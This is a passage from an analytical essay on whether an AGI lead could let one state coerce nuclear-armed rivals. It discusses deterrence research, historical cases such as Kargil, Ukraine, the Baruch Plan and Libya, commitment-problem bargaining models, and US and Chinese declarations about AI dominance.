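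Bailo and Goldsmith therefore looked at three rivalries separately. For India and Pakistan, they combined other pairs of countries into an artificial pair that had fought about as much before 1990, the year to which they date Pakistan's bomb. They used the artificial pair's later conflict to estimate how much India and Pakistan would have fought without the bomb. The real pair had clearly more conflict. Conflict was not clearly higher between China and India after India acquired nuclear weapons, or between the United States and North Korea, though the data on North Korea cover only a few years after its first test.

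Both large-sample studies measured whether countries had nuclear weapons, but Snyder's claim was about whether either side could gain by striking first. Trager (2024) modelled this directly in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* and found that conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. In the model, that incentive depends on the other side's ability to retaliate and on what each side expects the other to do.

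The result supports Snyder's logic and suggests that an AGI leader would fight a rival with a secure deterrent more readily than one whose deterrent was in doubt. But it follows from the model's assumptions, and it is hard to confirm from history, because there have been few such rivalries and other things changed as their arsenals became more secure. It also doesn't mean that a leader could safely sink a nuclear power's whole navy.

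The Kargil war is the case scholars argue about most. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops seized mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. More than a thousand people died as India fought to remove them, but Indian forces did not cross the line. According to V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, political leaders held back mainly because they wanted international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly thinks the main reason was Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the question.

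Kargil doesn't fit Snyder's original account very well, because the weaker country started the fighting. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur explains this by reversing Snyder's logic. He argues that Pakistan could take the risk because a big war might well turn nuclear, and that danger would make India reluctant to use its stronger army. An AGI leader could face the same problem. Its weaker rival might make more small provocations, hoping that the leader would not dare to respond with full force.

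India's superiority still helped it recover most of the lost ground without crossing the Line of Control, and Pakistan withdrew under American pressure. India did not go on to punish Pakistan on Pakistani territory.

### Can a much stronger state make a nuclear power obey?

Winning a border fight is easier than making another government change its policy. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book on nuclear coercion, argues that a target is most likely to give in without a fight if it faces certain defeat or harm it cannot bear. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are poor tools for this, partly because such weapons are of little use for conquest.

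This argument is mostly about the limits on what the rival can do with its warheads. China could plausibly threaten nuclear war to avoid being conquered, but it would have trouble using the same threat to obtain Taiwan. The argument doesn't apply directly to an AGI leader, whose drones might be excellent at conquest.

The historical evidence is also strongest for defence. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000. It found that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, but that the opponents of nuclear states held back from violence during them.

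A leader that used AI to build many more nuclear weapons might still not make its rival back down. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 52 pairings of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the state with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. But Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, recalculated the uncertainty in his estimate, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. They tentatively found that having an arsenal that could survive an attack mattered more consistently than having the larger one, which would favour a rival with a few safe submarines.

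All this evidence has a serious weakness, which *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) calls a selection effect. A government that expects to lose a nuclear crisis will usually avoid starting one, so the crises that happened are not a fair sample of those that could have happened.

Winter-Levy argues that the United States has limited leverage over anything Russia cares about enough, even though its economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and its conventional forces are far superior. North Korea, which Fearon also uses as an example, holds out against the United States and South Korea, whose combined economy is about a thousand times the size of its own. Winter-Levy adds that states have a very mixed record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents with sanctions, cyberattacks and information operations.

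These comparisons make nuclear weapons look somewhat more important than they are. The American economy is only about four times the size of Russia's after adjusting for prices, and the adjusted figure is the better measure of how many tanks each could build. North Korea was also hard to coerce before it had nuclear weapons, because its artillery could hit Seoul and China might have come to its aid. Still, both examples count against the view that a huge economic lead automatically gives a country control over its rivals.

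### What does the war in Ukraine show?

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies supported Ukraine but did not send forces to fight, even though NATO's conventional forces were stronger than Russia's. It is reasonable to think Russia's nuclear warheads were a large part of the reason, because President Biden said publicly that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war.

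Russia's nuclear arsenal did not stop NATO countries from arming Ukraine. Western governments hesitated over tanks, then fighter aircraft, then missiles that could reach into Russia, but eventually supplied all of them. In August 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, seized part of Russia's Kursk region. In June 2025 it smuggled drones deep into Russia and destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear warheads. Russia responded to both attacks with conventional weapons.

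The attack on the bombers is the closest thing so far to a test of Amodei's question. Ukrainian drones hit part of Russia's nuclear force, and Russia did not use the rest. But Ukraine was not about to conquer Russia, and the attack left Russia's submarines and missiles intact, so Russia's restraint is little evidence of how it would respond to a drone swarm over Moscow.

Some people see the whole war as an example of the stability–instability paradox, with Russia free to invade because its nuclear weapons kept NATO out. A commentary for E-International Relations questions this view. The paradox explains the invasion only if Russia would not have invaded in a world where neither it nor the United States had nuclear weapons, and nobody can check that. Russia has invaded many neighbours without nuclear weapons.

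The war fits a broader pattern. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies reached conflicting results because they overlooked proxy wars. When they counted those, pairs of nuclear-armed countries were significantly more likely to be in indirect conflict. An AGI leader might therefore get the most out of its weapons by giving them to a partner. American drones flown by Taiwanese crews would be less likely to start a nuclear war than if Americans flew them.

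### How could the weaker side respond?

A country that is losing the conventional competition can make its nuclear threats more believable by lowering its nuclear threshold, or preparing to use nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Kurita expects weaker states to do this with short-range or low-yield weapons. A threat to use one small warhead against a fleet is easier to believe than a threat to destroy Los Angeles over a lost naval battle.

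A state could use such weapons to try to fight and win a limited nuclear war, which requires a large and varied arsenal. Or it could use one or two warheads to create a risk that the war will escalate out of control, and wait for the other side to back down. Kurita thinks weaker states will probably choose the second approach because it is cheaper. It works only if the war could actually escalate out of control, so a weaker state may not want the nuclear balance to be too stable.

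The leader would look for attacks just below the new threshold, and might misjudge where that threshold was. It could also misread the weaker side's defensive preparations as new aggression and build still more weapons. This is a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself frighten the other into doing the same.

Winter-Levy mentions that a rival worried about interference with its command network might also let lower-ranking officers decide when to launch. That protects the deterrent against a cyberattack, but it means more people can start a nuclear war by mistake.

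Russia has already lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons. Its 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack when the existence of the state was in danger. The version that President Putin signed in November 2024 requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information that a massive attack by aircraft, missiles or drones is crossing its border. An AGI leader's drone swarm would fit that description. Both versions also cover attacks on sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation, in language broad enough to include a cyberattack.

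A doctrine is also propaganda, and Russia published this one while trying to discourage Western help for Ukraine. Russia has not acted on the doctrine, although Ukrainian drones regularly cross the border.

China's official position is the opposite. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and it repeated the promise in a white paper in November 2025. Taken literally, the promise means that the United States could defeat China in a conventional war without fear of nuclear attack.

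The Pentagon doubts that China would keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first in all circumstances. Its 2024 report on the Chinese military judged that China would probably consider using them first if a defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. China also made the promise when it expected to survive a conventional war. If American AI made China's army nearly useless, China would have much more reason to break the promise, and it could do so quickly.

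### What is dominance below the threshold good for?

A leader's chances depend mostly on how much the rival would lose by giving in.

| What the leader wants | Chance of success | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To protect an ally from attack | Good | The rival can stop and keep everything it already has |
| To win a limited war away from the rival's homeland | Fair | The rival would lose badly but survive |
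| To make the rival restrict its AI programme | Doubtful | The rival may think its survival depends on catching up |
| To make the rival give up its nuclear weapons or its government | Very poor | The rival has little left to lose by escalating |

An AGI leader could conquer a country without nuclear weapons much as a great power could have done in 1900, unless a nuclear-armed ally was willing to take a serious risk on that country's behalf. Subnuclear dominance therefore matters a great deal to Taiwan, Japan and Poland, even if it wouldn't let either the United States or China rule the other.

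An AGI leader would probably want most to restrict the rival's AI programme, because that would keep the rival from catching up. The leader could slow the programme with cyberattacks, and the rival would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over a ruined training run. Bombing datacentres on the rival's territory would be far more dangerous. If the rival believed the leader would eventually learn to find its submarines, it would see a permanent limit on its own AI as a slower way of losing its deterrent, and might resist the limit almost as hard as an invasion.

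## What are the losers of the race offered, and could they trust it?

If an AGI leader can't force a nuclear-armed rival to restrict its AI programme, it may be able to persuade the rival by offering it benefits in return. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both include a deal for the losers in their plans for winning the race. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes one that doesn't require anyone to win first.

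Amodei's 2026 version of the entente strategy is more specific about what coalition members would get. Besides chips and help with defence, they would receive chipmaking equipment, faster access to new medicines and shared intelligence. In return they would adopt common rules on dangerous AI and reject AI-powered repression, with safeguards such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. Staying outside the coalition would become less and less attractive.

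Amodei's promise that members would keep full authority over their own affairs is nearly true for Canada, which would have little to change. But the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up tools it may think it needs to stay in power.

In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Anders Corr (2025) describes how the offer might work. Corr, who publishes the Journal of Political Risk and supports the plan, would offer China AI-enhanced goods and services if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. The democracies would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that Chinese citizens could build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. A Chinese official who read this would conclude that if China made the first concession, the democracies would respond with a campaign to replace its government.

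Aschenbrenner would make his offer later and ask for less. In *Situational Awareness*, he proposes to approach China "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and a nonproliferation regime, which presumably means not building its own superintelligence. These terms would leave the Communist Party in power, although preventing a permanent dictatorship is one of his main reasons for racing.

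Under O'Keefe's bargain, members would regulate their most advanced AI to a common safety standard, share its benefits, and keep chips and dangerous models away from countries that refused to join. Poorer members could choose among subsidised access to AI models, computing power to run them, training and cash. The core members would be the United States and its allies, which by his figures contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. He leaves open whether to admit China, but thinks that if China learned to make advanced chips on its own, the scheme would be much weaker without it.

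| | Amodei | Aschenbrenner | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the laggard receives | Chips, medicines, shared intelligence and defence | Noninterference and the peaceful benefits of superintelligence | AI models, computing power, training or cash |
| What it gives up | Competing with the democracies and using AI for repression | Presumably its own superintelligence | Unregulated advanced AI and chip sales to outsiders |
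| When the offer comes | From the start, on terms that get worse for outsiders | Once an American victory is clear | Before anyone has won |
| Who enforces it | The coalition, by withholding chips | The United States, ultimately by force | International inspectors and other members, who can expel a cheat and cut off its chips |

All three plans explain how to punish a laggard that breaks its word. Only O'Keefe discusses restraining the leader. He suggests that members adopt procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but doesn't explain what would happen if the United States ignored those procedures.

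### Why is a generous promise hard to believe?

James Fearon, who later wrote about AGI, studied this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to keep its demands moderate, but no court or police force will hold it to that promise later. Its weakening rival foresees this and may attack while it still can.

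Fearon's account doesn't require either government to be dishonest or aggressive. They understand each other perfectly and would both like to avoid a war. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept", even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914, for example, Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia had finished arming, Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with a more assertive Russian policy, so the promise wasn't worth making.

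Suppose the United States and China are dividing 100 units of wealth and influence a year for ten years. If China attacks the American AI project now, the conflict destroys 20 units a year, and China has an even chance of getting all the rest for the decade. Attacking is therefore worth 0.5 × 80, or 40 units a year and 400 in all. The United States offers China 60 units a year, or 600 in all.

After the first year, however, the United States has superintelligence and would win a conflict 95 percent of the time. China could then get only 4 units a year by fighting (0.05 × 80), so the United States can cut China's share to 4 and expect China to accept it. China therefore values the offer at 96 (60 + 9 × 4) and attacks, although both countries would have been better off if the United States could have committed to giving China the full 600.

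Giving China more at the start doesn't help enough. Even if it got all 100 units in the first year, its total would be only 136. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the most a rising state can credibly promise is everything today plus whatever it couldn't secure by force tomorrow. In this example, the United States could secure 0.95 × 80 = 76 units a year by fighting, so it can credibly leave China at most 24 a year. China's total would then be at most 100 + 9 × 24 = 316, still less than 400.

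Powell also shows that the speed of the change matters. If both states care enough about the future, bargaining in his model breaks down when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the stronger state's chance of winning and d is the share of everything that war destroys. With d at 20 percent, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points is too much, and the rise in the example is 45. If the same advantage built up over several years, the two states might be able to adjust their bargain at each step. If war destroyed half of everything, no rise would be large enough to cause one. On this model, the prospect of nuclear war discourages a laggard from fighting over bad terms, and the danger comes from attacks that look cheap, such as sabotaging a datacentre.

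*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state gets superintelligence. But an attack may not solve China's problem either. Leventoğlu and Slantchev's *The Armed Peace* (2007) objects that the standard theory doesn't specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. If an attack gained China only two years before the Americans rebuilt, it would be worth 112 to China (2 × 40 + 8 × 4). The United States could offer more than that by handing over everything in the first year.

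Governments also sometimes keep promises they could break, because they believe in what they promised or want others to trust them. In the example, China should accept if it is more than about 60 percent sure that the United States will go on paying 60 units a year. That is still a lot of confidence to place in a promise that several presidents would have to keep. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the Biden administration, shortly before leaving office, sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would repeal the rule, days before it was due to take effect. Some countries welcomed the repeal, but it also gave governments a reason to doubt that American terms would last.

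Growth could make the offer much more attractive. If AI made the total fourteen times larger, as it would after a decade at Aschenbrenner's growth rates, China's 4 percent would be worth 56 units a year, more than the 40 it could get today by attacking. A leading country that rich might also gain little from being stingy. But China's leaders would be most likely to fight over Taiwan and the Communist Party's hold on power, neither of which grows with the economy. Even the 4 percent assumes that China keeps some chance of winning a conflict. If it had none, its share would depend entirely on American goodwill.

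### How have similar offers worked out?

The closest precedent for a leader offering terms to its main rival is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. No country would have been able to veto punishing a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first. It abstained when the plan came to a vote that December, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

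The two sides disagreed about which should trust the other first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China would likewise accept limits while America kept its superintelligence. The comparison fails in two ways, though. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and might have refused any terms. He could also expect to catch up within a few years, whereas a country that couldn't catch up would have more reason to take a deal it didn't trust.

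Aschenbrenner prefers another precedent, the offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation, which he calls "the only path that's been shown to work". Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of 1953 led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects what they do with it. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

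Almost every country has joined the treaty, and only nine have nuclear weapons, so this bargain has done much better than the Baruch Plan. The stronger side has kept its promises less well. The nuclear powers still have about 12,000 warheads, and O'Keefe admits that some people in poorer countries think too little of the benefit has been shared. Sharing was also risky for the suppliers. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States.

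But the Soviet Union, the rival superpower, helped write the treaty and kept all its weapons. The treaty is therefore a reasonable model for what Amodei or O'Keefe would offer Brazil or Indonesia, but a poor one for what they would offer China. *America First Meets Safety First*, in AI Frontiers, also notes that American and Soviet commercial interests competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries. A country that disliked Washington's terms could try Moscow. If only one country had superintelligence, the others would have no alternative supplier.

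The Budapest Memorandum of 1994 is the example a Chinese negotiator would be most likely to raise. Ukraine agreed to give up about 1,900 strategic warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it, but the memorandum didn't oblige anyone to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Boris Yeltsin may have meant the promise when he signed it, but Russia later grew stronger and Vladimir Putin broke it.

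Ukraine's position was weaker than China's would be. Moscow controlled the warheads' launch codes, so Ukraine didn't have a working deterrent to trade, although it might eventually have built one. Such promises also don't always fail. Kazakhstan gave up its Soviet warheads for similar assurances, and nobody has attacked it.

Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003. The United States lifted sanctions and restored diplomatic relations. In 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi, NATO bombed his forces, and rebels killed him. North Korea's government said at the time that the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm Libya.

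The deal probably wasn't a trick. President Bush could not have known in 2003 that Libyans would rise up eight years later, and NATO intervened under a UN resolution to protect civilians. Libya was also years away from having a bomb, so it gave up only the prospect of a deterrent. But the case illustrates Fearon's argument better than deliberate deceit would have, because the deal went wrong for Gaddafi when circumstances changed and he had nothing left to keep NATO out.

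### Do nuclear weapons make the bargain easier?

A country that has fallen behind in the race and lost its deterrent is in roughly Gaddafi's position. Aschenbrenner's practical reason for offering China a deal is to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western project. That reason holds only while China can still do serious damage. If the United States could destroy China's nuclear forces, China would have no way to punish it for breaking the deal, and the United States would have less need to offer one.

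The promise is easier to believe if China keeps its deterrent. Suppose in the earlier example that its submarines survive and its odds in a conflict stay even. After the first year it could still get 40 units a year by fighting, so it could refuse any offer from the United States below that. By accepting the deal, China would get at least 60 + 9 × 40, or 420, which is more than the 400 it would get from attacking now.

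However, the deterrent could enforce only the United States' promise of noninterference, not its promised deliveries of chips or cancer drugs. To enforce those, China would need a smaller threat, such as withholding the rare-earth metals whose export it restricted in 2025.

A secure deterrent would also make China less interested in a deal, because Aschenbrenner mainly offers noninterference, much of which a nuclear power already has. Amodei's offer is more attractive because it includes medicines and economic growth, which nuclear weapons can't provide. But if accepting it meant dismantling AI surveillance and letting in foreign information, the Communist Party could safely decline.

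A leader could therefore impose a deal most easily on a disarmed rival, but that rival would also be the hardest to convince that the leader would keep it. If the rival kept its weapons, the leader would have to offer something the rival valued and ask for something it could do without.

### What could make the promise believable?

One proposal is to agree on terms before anybody has a large lead. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* calls early cooperation "the cheapest antidote" to the fear that a front-runner creates. It argues that people will probably recognise the moment AI became decisive only in hindsight. If so, Aschenbrenner's plan to wait until victory is clear could mean waiting too long. Early on, neither country knows who will lose, so both also have a selfish reason to write fair terms for the loser.

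But signing early doesn't bind anyone later. If the United States signed in 2027 and got superintelligence in 2030, it would have as much power to rewrite the terms as if it had signed in 2029. Early agreement helps mainly if it also keeps either side from getting far ahead, which makes it much like an agreement not to race. Rivals can reach such an agreement in steps, and the same essay recommends commitments that get progressively stronger.

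Fearon suggests a different remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. This may be in its own interest, because its rival then has less reason to attack. He points out that when European powers gained territory, they sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. The equivalent for AI would be a joint programme that neither country could use without the other's consent.

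Shared control raises the same questions as the Baruch Plan. The programme may never do anything if every member has a veto, but without vetoes the majority can turn it against the minority. The government hosting the datacentres could also seize them. O'Keefe thinks it is not yet possible to create an international body that states would trust to regulate their AI industries directly, so he proposes common standards that each government enforces at home. Joint control by the two leaders, the United States and China, might not reassure smaller countries. Tegmark expects that once the two had adopted their own safety standards, they would have an incentive to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into following those standards.

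The leader could also keep some of its chips in the laggard's country as collateral. If a large part of the computing power that American companies relied on were in China, the Chinese government could seize it if the Americans broke their word. O'Keefe warns that a country could also take the chips and AI models it had received, leave the agreement and build whatever it liked. He mentions hardware locks that might block forbidden uses, but says nobody knows how well they would withstand a determined government. The laggard would also be wary of locks that the leader had designed.

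Chips also go out of date. If the world's computing power doubled every year, a stock that began as half of the total would be about 3 percent of it four years later. The laggard would need constant new deliveries, which the leader could stop. Even friendly countries may not get enough chips to have real leverage. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), recommends building datacentres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to preserve the American lead in computing power. The United States is unlikely to offer China more.

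The remaining proposal is to guarantee that the laggard's nuclear deterrent survives. The leader could promise not to deploy large missile shields or ocean-wide networks of submarine detectors, and could accept its rival building more submarines. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* describes a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentive for a first strike by giving priority to "highly survivable systems". Aschenbrenner's own view of arms control supports this approach, although the deal he would offer China does not meet his condition for stability. In a footnote, he says the treaties of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could overwhelm the other with a crash programme.

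This guarantee is better than the others because the laggard would hold the means of enforcing it. But the leader might be able to undo it in secret, for instance with better analysis of its satellite images. Public promises to limit defences don't always last either. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972 and withdrew in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice.

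Ronald Reagan tried to reassure the Soviet Union about missile defence by offering to share the technology. When he repeated the offer at Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev said he couldn't take it seriously, because the United States wouldn't even share milking machines. An American president who wanted China to believe a promise to share superintelligence could start by sharing something smaller, such as medicines or older chips, and keep supplying it for years. But a fast race might not leave enough time for that. Guaranteeing China's nuclear deterrent would also mean giving up the decisive military advantage that was supposed to justify the race.

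## Do declared aims of AI supremacy make rivals race harder?

The American government has come closer to announcing the opposite of such a guarantee. In July 2025 the White House published its *AI Action Plan*, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. If Chinese leaders take that as a threat to their nuclear deterrent, they have a reason to speed up their own AI programme or build more missiles, and the statement could leave America less safe.

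### How does one country's safety become another's danger?

The political scientist John Herz described the general problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). When no higher authority can protect them, groups gather power to defend themselves. This makes other groups less secure, so they gather more power too. Herz called the result a "vicious circle", and it can happen even if nobody wants a war.

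*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the British navy as an example. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open. Its foreign secretary thought the fleet couldn't endanger Germany, because no victory at sea would bring the British any nearer to Berlin. But it could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, so the Germans had good reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

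Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose a country spends $100 million on weapons, and its rival can restore its safety for $50 million. The first country then needs only $25 million to respond, and the responses keep shrinking until the two have spent about $200 million between them. If each dollar instead takes $1.20 to offset, the responses grow to $120 million, $144 million and $173 million, and continue to grow.

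The other variable is whether anyone can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A line of forts can't invade anybody, so a country that builds one frightens its neighbours much less than a country that builds heavy tanks. Combining the variables gives four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but peaceful states can manage it |
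| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and others get some warning | Doubly stable |

Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". Jervis counts a shield over a country's cities as offensive, because it would let that country attack without fear of retaliation. He counts missile submarines as defensive, because they are poor tools for finding and sinking other missile submarines, and the threatening equipment is whatever can hunt them.

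### Why is AI supremacy such an alarming aim?

If China's leaders believe the disarming premise, they will think attack has the advantage, because whoever builds superintelligence first could take away the other's deterrent. They will also have trouble telling what an American AI project is for. A model that helps to design medicines might also analyse sonar recordings, and the datacentre would look the same from a satellite. Together, these two conditions make the world Jervis called doubly dangerous.

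If China's leaders don't believe the premise, they will find AI just as ambiguous but much less frightening, because they can expect to keep their deterrent by building decoys and quieter submarines. That puts them in the top right of the table.

A belief can therefore be dangerous even when it is false. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world largely because its leaders expected attackers to win quickly. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but the generals didn't learn this until the war had started. Jervis also thought the 1950s would have been more hazardous if American and Soviet leaders had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. American writers who keep telling China that superintelligence will disarm it are encouraging the same kind of fear,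 whether or not they are right.

Seeking a lead in AI threatens rivals less than seeking dominance over them. A country can have better models than its rivals without making those rivals less safe. But two countries can't both dominate each other, so if one seriously pursues dominance, the other has to resist or submit.

### What have governments and companies declared?

The most threatening claims have come from people with the least authority. Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces, held no public office. Company leaders have more influence but don't speak for the government either. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) collects many of their statements. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement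 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to armed forces, has said of AI that "we have to dominate".

The US–China commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI was closer to policy. It was the first of 32 recommendations in a November 2024 report, according to MeriTalk, and the commission defined AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission only advises Congress (Axios, 2025), so a Chinese reader would be wrong to treat its report as a decision. But advisers can gain power, as did Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Karp and later became an under secretary of state.

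The *AI Action Plan* is presidential policy, and its language is stronger. Computer Weekly quotes Trump's preamble, which calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Asia Times quotes the plan as saying that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "economic and military benefits", though the White House's web page for the plan has "security" instead of "military".

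The policies behind the declared aims are mostly commercial, including faster permits for datacentres and the promotion of American exports. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". This is a goal about market share, although the language could easily describe a military campaign.

Official statements in 2026 kept the same tone. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump said in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

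| Who | Authority | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Private citizen | Superiority over rivals, including nuclear ones |
| Amodei, 2024 | Head of an AI company | Military superiority for a coalition of democracies |
| US–China commission, 2024 | Advises Congress | To be first to acquire AGI |
| *AI Action Plan*, 2025 | Presidential policy | Global dominance, mostly through exports and standards |
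| Trump, September 2026 | President | To keep leading China "and all others" |
| China's AI development plan, 2017 | Government policy | To be a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| China's Five-Year Plan, 2026 | Government policy | To "explore development paths" for general AI |

Only Aschenbrenner's aim openly involves defeating a rival's nuclear weapons. But Chinese planners read the AI documents alongside other US policy. In January 2025 Trump ordered work on a missile shield against "peer" adversaries as well as smaller ones. A planner in Beijing could reasonably connect a shield meant to stop Chinese missiles with a declared wish for unchallenged dominance.

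China has military ambitions for AI too. Anthropic reports that Chinese military strategists see the "intelligentization" of their forces as the way to catch up with the US military and eventually surpass it. The most famous claim about AI supremacy came from Russia's Vladimir Putin, who told students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, though he added that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly.

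### Is China racing to build AGI?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* counts a country as racing if the goal of reaching AGI before others is the main driver of its decisions about advanced AI. China's public record doesn't fit that description well. Its main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need to do. China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

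Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls it a dangerous fiction because it could provoke the race it describes. He and his co-authors have traced how American companies use the story to get what they want. One of those co-authors wrote the Transformer article.

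Some of those who warned about Chinese competition also wanted public money or lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later decided the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead". OpenAI's comments on the plan for AI policy mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules.

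However, a claim can be true even if a company profits from it. A secret Chinese project would not appear in a Five-Year Plan, and China's restraint may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of interest. If American export controls are the reason China isn't racing, that supports Anthropic's case for keeping them. The United States isn't racing very consistently either, since it has allowed sales of some advanced chips to China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

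Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also has some tension in it. Americans have talked loudly about an AI race for years, so if China still isn't racing to AGI, that talk has not yet done much to provoke it.

That may be because Chinese leaders don't take AGI seriously enough to be frightened. If they change their minds, perhaps after a spectacular demonstration, they could look back on a long record of American statements, including ones that had no effect in 2025, and see a warning they had missed.

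### Have American statements changed what rivals do?

Direct evidence is scarce. In July 2025 Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This secondhand remark is better evidence that the statement hurt China's safety advocates than that it sped up China's research. But a country whose safety advocates have lost influence is likely to take more risks.

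The American reaction to China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI is better documented. American technology and defence circles took the plan as a warning, and an article sponsored by a defence contractor compared the moment to the space race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. China's declared aim was only one cause, since AI was also improving and companies were lobbying for contracts. An American document about "dominance" in AI could plausibly help to alarm Beijing likewise.

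Demonstrations of ability seem to have had faster effects. After DeepSeek released a strong model on the day of Trump's inauguration, David Sacks cited it as proof that the race was close and that Trump had been right to cancel Joe Biden's rules on AI. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its model with unusual hacking ability, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst reacted to that ability by writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

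A fear of being disarmed should show up most clearly in a country's nuclear forces, but China's buildup began too early for AI rhetoric to explain much of it. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 500 by 2023. In 2021, researchers studying satellite photographs found that China was building hundreds of new missile silos. Aschenbrenner didn't publish his essays until June 2024. People were talking about an AI race before then, but nothing in the public record suggests that this led China to build the silos.

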